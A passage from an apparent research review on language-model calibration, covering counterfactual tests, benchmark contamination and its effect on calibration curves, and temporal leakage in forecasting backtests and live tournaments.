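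The open-weight models may have failed because they had to write so much, rather than because they had recited their answers to the original problems. A separate experiment gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, so a long stretch of their own writing was enough to cause errors. Decoding a scrambled problem also takes a lot of writing. The cap of 32,000 tokens per response added to the failures, because any response that reached it counted as wrong.

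The small drops show that GPT-5.4 can follow unusual decoding instructions, but this test can't show whether it then solves the problem or remembers the answer. Every scrambled problem has the same answer as the published version from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, so a model that can decode the text could then recall the answer, much as a model could turn "headphones" back into "dogs".

### Real and invented names

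Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, removed that possibility by changing the facts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten new versions of each introduction by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version coherent, so that events stayed in order and parts still added up to their totals. The text contained everything a model needed to answer the questions, except for those that asked for missing information, which the model was supposed to decline.

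All nine models tested did worse with the invented facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which means it made nearly 1.8 times as many errors. On reasoning questions whose answers changed along with the facts, the models lost 6.5 to 8.1 points. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reduce these losses. A version of Olmo 3 trained to reason was more accurate than the ordinary version on both kinds of text, but its drop was larger.

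Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about the invented program were true facts about the real Apollo program. The share would probably be higher if the models were reciting facts about Apollo. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors, and that familiarity affects reasoning in some less direct way.

The low rate of copying is weaker evidence against recall than it seems, because once every name and date has changed, the text gives a model no cue to the Apollo program or the stored answer. Recall could still have raised accuracy on the real version by correcting mistakes in reading or arithmetic. Two other results fit this explanation. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same after the replacement, only three of the nine models showed a significant drop, although the text was just as unfamiliar. Accuracy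 also fell as the share of replaced facts rose towards half, but partly recovered when all of them were new. A half-changed text still contains cues to the real facts that can conflict with its new ones.

The question 15 + 26 in base 9 has the same digits as the base-10 sum, so the full cue for the memorized base-10 answer is present. Counterfactual arithmetic is therefore better than a text in which every name is new for testing whether a memorized answer interferes.

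Performance drops more in other tests, but often because their changes make the questions harder. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) rewrote logic puzzles in forms meant to be equivalent, and performance fell by an average of 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for the reasoning model o4-mini. Some of the rewritten number series had 32-character codes in place of the numbers. In the family puzzles, "A is the brother of B" became "A is the sister-in-law's husband of B", which isn't equivalent, because A could instead be married to B's wife's sister.

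The size of a drop also varies with the change and the model. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites an earlier test in which adding a single clause to school mathematics problems cut accuracy by up to 65%. When the paper's own experiments added distracting material to problems from the same set, only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording benchmark questions sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it. If models had only memorized the original wording, rewording should only have lowered it. A drop on one changed version may therefore partly reflect sensitivity to phrasing.

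### Confidence on both versions

These experiments measured accuracy, and a model with low accuracy can still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model's average confidence in base 10 is 0.98 and its accuracy is 98%. In base 9 its accuracy is 39%. If its average confidence also falls to 0.39, it can be as well calibrated as before. If its confidence stays at 0.98, its ECE is at least 0.59. If its confidence falls only partway, to 0.7, its ECE is still at least 0.31.

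The last case is quite likely even when the rules don't change. When Michael and colleagues narrowed the margin allowed for guesses about age at death, overconfidence grew. A model that is overconfident in base 9 might therefore just be adjusting its confidence too little for difficulty.

The result may also depend on how confidence is measured. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on the same hard multiple-choice questions, using several prompt formats. The main models tested answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. On a counterfactual task, token probabilities could fall sharply while the model still wrote "95%".

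*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) recorded model confidence on original and changed versions of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In one question, an alarm has a 42% chance of ringing for people who don't drink coffee and a 66% chance for people who do, and the model must decide whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. The changed version replaced key words with symbols such as $X_1$. Confidence was the larger of the rescaled token probabilities of "yes" and "no".

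On questions about the effects of an intervention, the average accuracy of five small open models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Their confidence also fell, by two to five times as much on answers that changed from right to wrong as on answers that stayed right. For Qwen2.5 14B, it fell by an average of 0.135 on answers that became wrong and 0.025 on those that stayed right. Yu and Zhou argue that the models must have been uncertain about their new errors, because random disturbance would have lowered confidence equally in both groups.

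That argument leaves out a selection effect. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, and the new wording moves this probability up or down at random. The answer changes only if the probability drops below 0.5, and many of those drops will end just below it, say at 0.45. The wrong answer then has a confidence of 0.55, which is 0.25 lower than before. Random noise alone can therefore produce larger falls in confidence on the answers that change.

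Some of the changed questions were also defective. In the coffee example, the replacement turned "drinking" into $X_2$ but left "drink" alone, so the model had to judge whether "$X_2$ coffee" makes the alarm more likely without being told what $X_2$ means. Qwen2.5 14B answered the original correctly with a confidence of 1.000 and the changed version wrongly with 0.547. Lower confidence is reasonable when a question no longer makes sense. Consistent with this, *HLE-Verified* (2026) found that models' stated confidence rose on faulty questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult expert questions, after the project's reviewers repaired them.

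A rough calculation suggests that confidence fell less than accuracy in Yu and Zhou's experiment too. Qwen2.5 14B got 64% of the original intervention questions right, and its accuracy fell by 8.6 points. If all the changes were from right to wrong, the questions it had originally got right lowered average confidence over the whole set by only about 2.5 points. For average confidence to fall as much as accuracy, confidence on the other 36% would have had to drop by about 17 points on average, more than it did even on the answers that changed. Some answers probably changed from wrong to right as well, which would alter these numbers, so the calculation is only weak evidence of overconfidence. Computing the ECE on each version would be a better test.

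Borah and colleagues report a much larger effect, with token-level confidence 50% to 80% lower on rewritten puzzles in the later layers of the network. But they measured how well the model predicts each next word as it reads the puzzle, not how likely it is to answer correctly. An oddly worded sentence is hard to predict even for a model that will solve the puzzle easily. *MMBench-Live* (2026) also compares confidence across wordings, but to test whether benchmark questions have leaked.

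A better experiment would compare a familiar task with a changed one at equal accuracy. GPT-4 came close to this in arithmetic, getting 88.4% of two-digit sums right in base 9 with 16 worked examples and 87.1% of three-digit sums right in base 10 with none. If its confidence came from a general uncertainty signal, it should average about 0.88 on both tasks. If its confidence depended instead on how familiar the sums looked, the model should be overconfident in base 9, especially when it wrongly gives the base-10 answer. The worked examples might themselves raise confidence, so the experiment would also need to test base-10 addition with examples, using sums long enough to lower accuracy to the same level.

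## Benchmark questions that leaked into the training data

When a test question leaks into the training data, a model may give the memorized correct answer with high confidence, even if it could not have worked it out. Leaked questions can therefore raise a model's benchmark score and improve its calibration curve, which plots accuracy against confidence.

### Searching the training text

If the training text is available, researchers can search it for leaked questions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built a compressed index that can find any string of characters in 46 terabytes of text within seconds. They used it to check up to 1,000 questions from each of 24 benchmarks. They cut every question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at each word, and counted how many of them occur in a corpus. They call a question dirty if at least 80% of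 its strings occur in the corpus.

The table gives the percentage of dirty questions in some of the benchmarks. The Pile's text ends in 2020, and the text of DCLM-baseline, another training corpus, ends in 2022. The last two columns are for web crawls from early 2025.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | CC-2025-05 | CC-2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
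| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

More MMLU questions appear in DCLM-baseline than in the newer crawls, probably because DCLM-baseline is a larger, filtered selection from a decade of crawls. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so 10% of it is three questions.

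Some dirty questions appear without their answers. Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the matches. In DCLM-baseline, about 85% of the dirty questions appeared with the correct answer and 11% without it. In the first 2025 crawl, the figures were 64% and 30%. A few matches were accidental. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" is a question in a commonsense benchmark, but it also occurs on a web page among unrelated sentences.

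An earlier study used a different method and got a similar result for MMLU. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, used a search engine to look for each question combined with its correct answer, then checked whether the matching page was in Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much of the training text for language models. They accepted small differences in wording. They found 29.1% of MMLU questions, and 24.3% of the questions appeared together with their answers.

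The two methods give different results for HellaSwag, where Li and colleagues matched 12.4% of the questions and Xu and colleagues matched none. Even with the same corpus, the measured share of a benchmark that has leaked depends on how much overlap counts as a match. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, looked for runs of eight tokens instead of long strings of characters. They found substantial overlap between the Pile and both HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard, for which the table shows 0.0.

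Strict matching misses paraphrases, translations and even copies that differ only in capitalization. Lenient matching catches some of these but also flags common phrases. For most models, neither method can show that the model trained on the text, because the developers don't release their training data.

### When overlap raises the score

Singh and colleagues measure the effect of leakage by the estimated performance gain, or EPG, which is a model's accuracy on the whole benchmark minus its accuracy on the clean part. Meta later used the same measure for its Llama 3 models. If a share $c$ of the questions is flagged, the definition implies

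$$\mathrm{EPG} = A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}} = c\,\bigl(A_{\text{flagged}} - A_{\text{clean}}\bigr)$$

where $A$ is accuracy. Suppose a search flags 300 of 1,000 questions, and a model gets 80% of those and 60% of the others right. Its accuracy on the whole set is 66%, so the EPG is 6 points. If the search flags 900 questions but the model does equally well on both parts, the EPG is zero.

Singh and colleagues computed the EPG on 13 benchmarks for four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models, whose training text they could search. For the largest Llama model, the EPG was 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 18 on the programming test HumanEval, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and the physical common-sense test PIQA. For the Pythia models, it was mostly between 2 and 8 points.

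Up to about half of the questions in two other benchmarks, the commonsense sets COPA and SIQA, had some overlap with the training text, but no model did significantly better because of it. With the most lenient settings, a search for overlap could flag up to about 90% of some mathematics and programming sets, but the Pythia models still showed no measurable gain.

Models may gain little from questions that overlap with their training data for several reasons. Many matches are trivial. A mathematics problem may share the words "a mosaic with chips of" with the training text, which doesn't help a model solve it. Sometimes the matching text doesn't contain the answer, as was the case for nearly a third of the dirty questions in the 2025 crawl. A weak model may also be unable to use what it has seen, which could explain why the Llama models gained on GSM8K and the Pythia models did not. On HellaSwag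 and TriviaQA, the larger Llama models benefited less than the smaller ones, probably because they already did well on the clean questions.

It can be hard to tell whether a partial match helped. One GSM8K problem is to find how many wheels are left after someone assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The closest training text contained the words "cars and 73 motorcycles", but with a different number of cars. Only the two larger of the four Llama models solved the problem. Singh and colleagues think the match probably mattered, but they acknowledge that one question isn't enough to be sure.

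The measured gain also depends on the search method. On PIQA, a search for matching runs of eight tokens flagged 67.9% of the questions, while a search for runs of ten flagged 33.8% and missed questions that had contributed to the score. Singh and colleagues got their best results by counting only the longest match in each question, so that short phrases from many different documents didn't add up. With this method, they found significant gains on MMLU for all seven models, but with each of the other three methods they found them for only two or three. Li and colleagues had earlier tested different models and found hardly any gain on MMLU, but gains of up to 7% on HellaSwag and 14% on a set of Chinese exam questions.

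These gains may be too high. For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues reported the gain at whichever threshold for flagging questions made it most statistically significant, which tends to select favourable chance results. Flagged questions may also be easier, since a question that many websites repeat is likely to be about a well-known subject. A model could then do better on them without having memorized any.

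### Planting questions on purpose

A controlled experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random which questions to leak. In *Memory Dial*, the training text included 50 random questions from each of five benchmarks, with their answers, repeated many times. Another 950 questions from each benchmark were held out. The experiment also varied how strongly training favoured memorization, by mixing the ordinary log loss with a second loss computed from artificially sharpened probabilities. The weight of the second loss is $\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0$ is ordinary training. The table gives the percentage accuracy of GPT-2 Small on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

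| $\alpha$ | Planted questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5 | 63.2 |
| 0.3 | 69.1 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 73.2 | 64.8 |

With ordinary training, the model did hardly any better on questions it had seen repeatedly than on new ones. Leakage had a clear effect only when the loss pushed the model towards memorization. As $\alpha$ rose to 0.6, ECE fell slightly, from 0.087 to 0.079. The paper doesn't report ECE separately for planted and held-out questions, so it's unclear whether the improvement extends to new ones.

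The numbers are rough. With 50 planted questions, one more right answer raises accuracy by two points. The paper also reports the same model's held-out accuracy on ARC at $\alpha = 0$ as 45.8% in another table. The experiment supports the claim that questions can be in the training data without affecting accuracy, but it is weak evidence about the size of any effect.

### Comparison with new and rephrased questions

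When the training text is secret, researchers can compare a model's scores on a benchmark with its scores on a newly written set of questions of the same kind and difficulty. GSM1k, written to match the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, is an early example. If a model does much better on the old questions, some of them have probably leaked.

The comparison needs large, closely matched sets. For a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, the difference between its scores on two sets of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a gap of up to about 3.5 points could be chance. If the twin is slightly harder than the benchmark, the gap would also look like leakage. The comparison can also miss leakage that helps with similar questions. In the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on half of a benchmark helped about as much on the other half, so comparing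 the two would have shown little or no gap. Questions about events after the end of training don't need a twin, though they have other problems.

Rephrasing the existing questions takes less work than writing new ones and keeps the same correct answers. But a model that has memorized a question often gets the rephrased version right too, so its accuracy may not change. *PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) therefore compares the model's confidence on the two versions.

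Their method first has a language model rephrase every question in the benchmark. The model under test answers both versions and then judges, for each, whether its own answer is correct. Its confidence is the token probability of "Yes" in this judgement, a measure Kadavath and colleagues introduced. For question $i$, let $d_i$ be the confidence on the original minus the confidence on the rephrased version. With $n$ questions, an average difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation $s_d$, the test statistic is

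$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose the average difference is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.2. With 400 questions, $t$ is 2. If the wording made no difference, a value this high would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This percentage is the p-value, and PaCoST reports leakage when it is below 5%. With only 100 questions, $t$ would be 1 and the result would not be significant.

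To validate the method, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on the answers to 1,000 biology questions from WMDP and compared these with 400 questions they had left out. WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and it came out after the models they tested. The table gives the p-values.

| Model | Planted questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
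| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 0.00000006 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.0002 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2, original | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, original | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The test detected leakage in both fine-tuned models and gave no false alarms. It also worked with samples of 100 questions. A simpler version, which asked the models to judge the correct answer instead of their own, missed the leakage in Llama 2.

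Zhang and colleagues then tested ten open models on six popular benchmarks. Of the 60 model-benchmark pairs, 24 had p-values below 5%, including four of the ten for MMLU. Chance alone would produce about three. The other 21 or so may not all be leaks, because the rephrased questions were not always equivalent. Human judges rejected about one in ten, and a model could reasonably be less confident about a badly worded question. The original models' results on WMDP suggest this effect is small, but other benchmarks may be harder to rephrase.

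PaCoST gives evidence that some of a model's confidence can come from the exact wording of a question, since the rephrased version has the same answer. This is what the stored-association hypothesis predicts. But the effect was small. A p-value of 0.00000006 with 1,000 questions corresponds to a $t$ of about 5.3, so the average difference was about a sixth of a standard deviation. Most of the model's confidence carried over to the new wording, which could be due to similarity-based association, a general uncertainty signal, or a habit of answering "Yes" whatever the question.

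### Overconfidence on questions that did not leak

Memorization can also affect a model's confidence on questions it has never seen. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues observed that the fine-tuned Llama 2 gave its chosen option a token probability of, for example, 0.99999, whether it was right or wrong. Another of their tests implies that it answered about 86% of the planted questions correctly and about 40% of the others. If its confidence was always close to 1, it was overconfident by roughly 14 points on the planted questions and 60 points on the others.

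Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, studied a less extreme case, in which the test questions had not leaked. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and compared the model after three and ten passes through the data. Accuracy on GSM8K was about the same (75.6% and 76.4%), but perplexity on the test solutions, which is the exponential of the average log loss per token, was about four and a half times as high after ten passes. Ruan and colleagues call this over-memorization. The model has memorized its training data so thoroughly that it assigns very low probability to other people's solutions to new problems, yet it still answers those problems about as accurately as before.

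The proposed cause is the log loss. Each training step raises the probability of the next token in the recorded solution and lowers that of every alternative, including the first token of an equally valid solution. After enough repetition, the model puts nearly all the probability on one continuation, which doesn't reduce accuracy if that continuation is usually sound. The same pattern appeared outside mathematics. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, perplexity rose from 4.5 after two passes to 40.5 after ten, while accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.0%.

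The over-memorized model was less well calibrated on mathematics problems than the normal model, with an ECE of 0.204 compared with 0.145, and it gave most of its answers a confidence above 0.9. This fits the earlier argument that calibration carries over to new text only while the loss on that text stays close to the training loss. An over-memorized model can be both nearly certain and nearly always right on its training problems, but it is about as certain on new problems and gets about a quarter of them wrong.

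Ruan and colleagues' measure of confidence exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it averages the token probabilities over the whole written solution. Most of those tokens are routine words and symbols that are easy to predict even when the final answer is doubtful. This may be why the normal model's ECE was also high. They compared one model at two points in training, so the increase of 0.059 may not be typical. ECE fell slightly in *Memory Dial*, so stronger memorization doesn't always make measured calibration worse.

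### A benchmark with leaked and clean questions

Leaked questions can make a model look calibrated when its confidence on new questions is wrong. Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked, and the model answers all of them correctly with a confidence of 0.99. Of the 700 clean questions, it answers 100 with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 70 right, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. It answers the other 600 with a confidence of 0.70 and gets 300 right, so it is overconfident by 20 points.

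A researcher who doesn't know which questions leaked will group the answers with confidence 0.95 and 0.99 together. The group has 400 answers with an average confidence of 0.98, and 370 of them, or 92.5%, are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore shrinks from 0.25 to 0.055.

| Measure | Clean questions only | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53% | 67% |
| Gap at high confidence | 0.25 | 0.055 |
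| ECE | 0.207 | 0.142 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.75 |

AUROC improves the most. On clean questions, the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. On the whole benchmark, its confidence seems quite useful because the leaked questions add 300 right answers with higher confidence than any wrong answer. A test of ranking is therefore no safer from leakage than a test of calibration.

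The high-confidence end of the curve changes most because leaked answers are concentrated there. Users also rely on this part most. Based on this benchmark, someone who acts only on answers with a confidence above 0.9 would expect an error rate of about 7.5%, but the rate on new questions would be 30%.

Whether leaked questions raise or lower a model's ECE depends on its calibration on the clean questions. If the model were perfectly calibrated on the clean questions, 300 correct answers to leaked questions at 0.99 confidence would barely change its ECE. If it answered the leaked questions correctly but with a confidence of only 0.7, it would be underconfident on them, which could cancel overconfidence on clean questions in the same group.

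### What a calibration curve on a public benchmark can establish

A calibration curve shows how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy on one set of questions. It is a good guide to other questions only if they resemble that set, including in the proportion whose answers were in the training data. That proportion is zero for questions nobody can answer yet, so a curve measured on leaked questions is not a good guide to them.

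The known rate of leakage does limit how misleading the curve can be. If a share $c$ of the questions leaked, and the model gets them all right at a confidence of 0.99, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{clean}} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{all}} + 0.01\,c}{1-c}$$

as long as both use the same confidence groups. The six base models that Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested had an average ECE of 0.062 on MMLU. If 27.7% of the questions had leaked to them, as in DCLM-baseline, their ECE on the rest would be at most about 0.09. Leakage on that scale could flatter these models, but it could not by itself produce their calibration. The limit would be looser if the models gave their memorized answers with less confidence, or if many paraphrased questions had escaped the search.

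Results on GSM8K support the same conclusion. The benchmark was almost absent from the older corpora, but the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were well calibrated on it when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

Comparing versions of one model is more informative than a single score. A base model and its post-trained version have seen the same pretraining text, so leakage in that text can't easily explain why ECE on MMLU rises after post-training. Poor calibration on a public benchmark is also harder to dismiss than good calibration, because leaked questions that the model answers correctly and confidently would usually make its calibration look better.

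The most useful check would be to plot separate calibration curves for flagged and clean questions, which is possible for any model with searchable training text. Because flagged questions may be easier, the comparison should use groups of questions on which the model is equally accurate. If the model were equally well calibrated on both, its calibration would not depend on having seen the questions themselves.

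## Forecasts of events after the end of training

A model whose training ended in August 2025 cannot have memorized the result of an election held that November. Questions about such events are therefore the cleanest way to rule out memorization of the answer, and they don't require a search of the training data for leaked copies. In the strictest version, the model makes its forecasts before the events happen. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) had four models with web search give probabilities for all 104 matches before kick-off. But outcomes can take months to arrive, so many researchers instead run backtests, in which they ask a model about past events as though the outcomes were still unknown.

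### How outcomes leak into backtests

A backtest depends on knowing when a model's training ended, and the published dates are approximate. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. Google gives March 2026 as the cutoff for one of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, but notes that the model's data on some subjects may end in January 2025. DeepSeek publishes no date for its model. A developer may also fine-tune a model on newer text after the published date, or replace the model with another. When Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google's service ran 3.6 instead.

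The date an outcome became known can be just as uncertain. Fezzi collected 136 trials that the official registry first listed as completed or terminated after 1 December 2025. In 27 of them, the main data collection had ended before 2024, so some outcomes may have been known much earlier.

The question itself can also contain clues to the answer. When a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the actual number, which is low if the trial stopped early. The ratio of the two numbers predicted completion with an AUROC of 0.755, without any language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a subtler leak. Newspapers write less about a company after it shuts down, so a program that generates questions from later articles will rarely produce one about it. The existence of a question about a company's 2025 results then suggests that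 the company survived.

Web search is a bigger problem, because the backtest has to hide every page written after the question's date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. For example, a 2016 article about North Korean missiles came with a list of related articles that mentioned a launch in December 2023.

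El Lahib and colleagues then gave the open model gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of leaks, and 0.108 with pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so nearly all of the apparent skill came from leaks. *Hindcast* (2026) replaces live search with a frozen archive. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps live search but blocks the pages that announce the outcomes and uses a second model to screen the results for leaks.

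### "Wisdom of LLM Crowds"

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) measured how much better models do on questions that resolved before their cutoffs. The questions came from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on events. Each had at least 75 traders and resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. The main set had 208 questions, of which 48 resolved after 1 September 2025, later than any model's cutoff. Douven added 46 more from this later period, for a total of 254 questions, 94 of which resolved after that date.

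Of the fifteen models, five were small and ran on a local computer, and ten were commercial and ran in the cloud. The prompt turned each question into a statement, for example that the Doomsday Clock would stand at a minute or less before midnight by the end of January 2026, and gave a date for interpreting it. It instructed the model to use only its training knowledge, think briefly and write a probability between 0 and 1, so confidence here is the probability the model wrote. Douven scored these probabilities with the Brier score, AUROC and accuracy, which is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%.

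For eleven models, some of the 208 questions had resolved before the model's cutoff. All eleven were more accurate on those questions, by 5 to 26 percentage points. The table gives the results for seven of them.

| Model | Questions resolved before cutoff | Accuracy before cutoff (%) | Accuracy after cutoff (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 77.8 | 51.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 156 | 69.9 | 44.2 |
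| Gemini Pro | 91 | 74.7 | 54.5 |
| Gemini Flash | 92 | 72.8 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27 | 55.6 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 65.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 27 | 63.0 | 58.0 |

Douven also averaged the forecasts within each group of models. On the main set, the local average had a Brier score of 0.345 and the cloud average 0.254, so the local score was 35.8% worse. On the clean questions, the scores were 0.340 and 0.312, a gap of 8.9%. The gap was 13.4% on the 48 clean questions from the original set, so the added questions don't explain the change. Douven concludes that much of the cloud models' apparent advantage came from knowing the outcomes.

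With this prompt and no search, both groups did worse on the clean questions than a constant forecast of 50%. The average of all fifteen models had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance.

Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro gave probabilities significantly further from 0.5 on questions that resolved before their cutoffs. The Claude models did not, although they too were more accurate on those questions. Douven suggests that calibration training discouraged the Claude models from expressing high confidence even when they knew the outcome.

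But the Gemini pattern is in one way better for calibration, because those models were more confident where they were more accurate. Claude Sonnet's accuracy was 26 points lower after its cutoff, so if its probabilities were about equally extreme before and after, its overconfidence was about 26 points greater on the later questions.

### Memorized outcomes or recent knowledge

A model can be more accurate on questions from before its cutoff without having memorized their outcomes. A model trained until August 2025 has read a lot about early 2025 and nothing about early 2026, so its background knowledge is more out of date for later questions. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call this recency. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' published cutoffs. Relative to human forecasts, four still did better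 on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by up to 0.061 in Brier score.

Zhang and Stadie prove that it is impossible to separate recency from leakage using only forecasts and outcomes. If a model's Brier score before its cutoff is 0.15, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1. Separating the two requires outside information. One option is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should go out of date gradually. Another is to compare the model with one that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge goes out of date in the same way.

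Douven's local models are too weak for that comparison. Their AUROC values on the main set were all below 0.5, so they had no forecasting skill that could decline as their knowledge went out of date. The drop from 35.8% to 8.9% therefore reflects both memorized outcomes and recency, in unknown proportions. Zhang and Stadie applied their own methods to leading models and found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, but no significant leakage in five other models that had done better on older questions.

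Even a partial memory of the outcome can distort a score, however. Zhang and Stadie model the forecast as a mixture of the probability $P_h$ that the model would have given without leakage and the outcome $Y$:

$$P = (1-w)\,P_h + w\,Y$$

The weight $w$ is 0 with no leakage and 1 with full memorization. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would have given a probability of 0.4 to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.36. With $w = 0.5$, its forecast rises to 0.7 and its squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

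Fezzi's study of cancer trials provides direct evidence of memorization. The models were shown each trial's design without its title or eight-digit registry number, and they gave the exact number for 43% to 69% of the 675 older trials. Their AUROC for predicting whether a trial would be completed was 0.72 to 0.90 on the older trials and 0.57 to 0.72 on the 136 newer ones.

Memorized outcomes don't seem to explain why some models did better than others. Claude Opus 5.5's training cutoff is six months later than GPT-5.5's, so if memorization explained its advantage, the advantage should have been largest on trials that ended between the two dates. Its AUROC was only 0.01 higher on those 93 trials, but 0.24 higher on the 43 that ended after both cutoffs. Only nine of the 43 trials stopped early, so the 0.24 figure is very uncertain.

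### Live tournaments

AI systems have done much better in live tournaments, where they can search the web and nobody knows the answers yet. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. On a yes-or-no question, the professionals' lead is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability for the actual outcome to the bots' probability for it. A lead of 0.26 points means the bots' probabilities for the actual outcomes were typically about 0.3% lower than the professionals', in relative terms. In the second quarter of 2025, the lead was 20.03 points, or about 18%.

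The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so either team's true lead could be as large as about six points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

This score partly reflects calibration because it penalizes overconfidence heavily. If the professionals give an event a 90% chance, the bots give it 99% and it doesn't happen, the bots lose 230 points on that question. A team that often made such mistakes would not have tied. But this evidence is indirect and applies to the combined forecast of ten systems, not to one model's probabilities.

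Results on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), support the same conclusion. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

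These systems consist of more than a single model. The leading one, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them.

It is hard to tell how much search helps. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. No search provider was clearly best, and the bot without search was not clearly worse than the one using Metaculus's usual news service. El Lahib and colleagues likewise found no benefit from leak-free pages.

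Metaculus also gave the same simple prompt to dozens of models. In all eight pairs of bots that differed only in reasoning effort, the one with the higher setting scored better. For years a bot with this prompt finished in the top ten, but in spring 2026 the best such bot came 18th of 173, behind more elaborate systems.

Averaging forecasts helps if the forecasters are good. In spring the best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. In summer the team of the ten best bots was almost level with the professionals, but a team of all 274 was 12.08 points behind.

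Reinforcement learning can improve calibration. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning with rewards for accurate probabilities, such as the Brier score, and tested them on 965 new questions. Every trained version had a lower Brier score and a lower ECE than the original model.

### Base rates and similar past events

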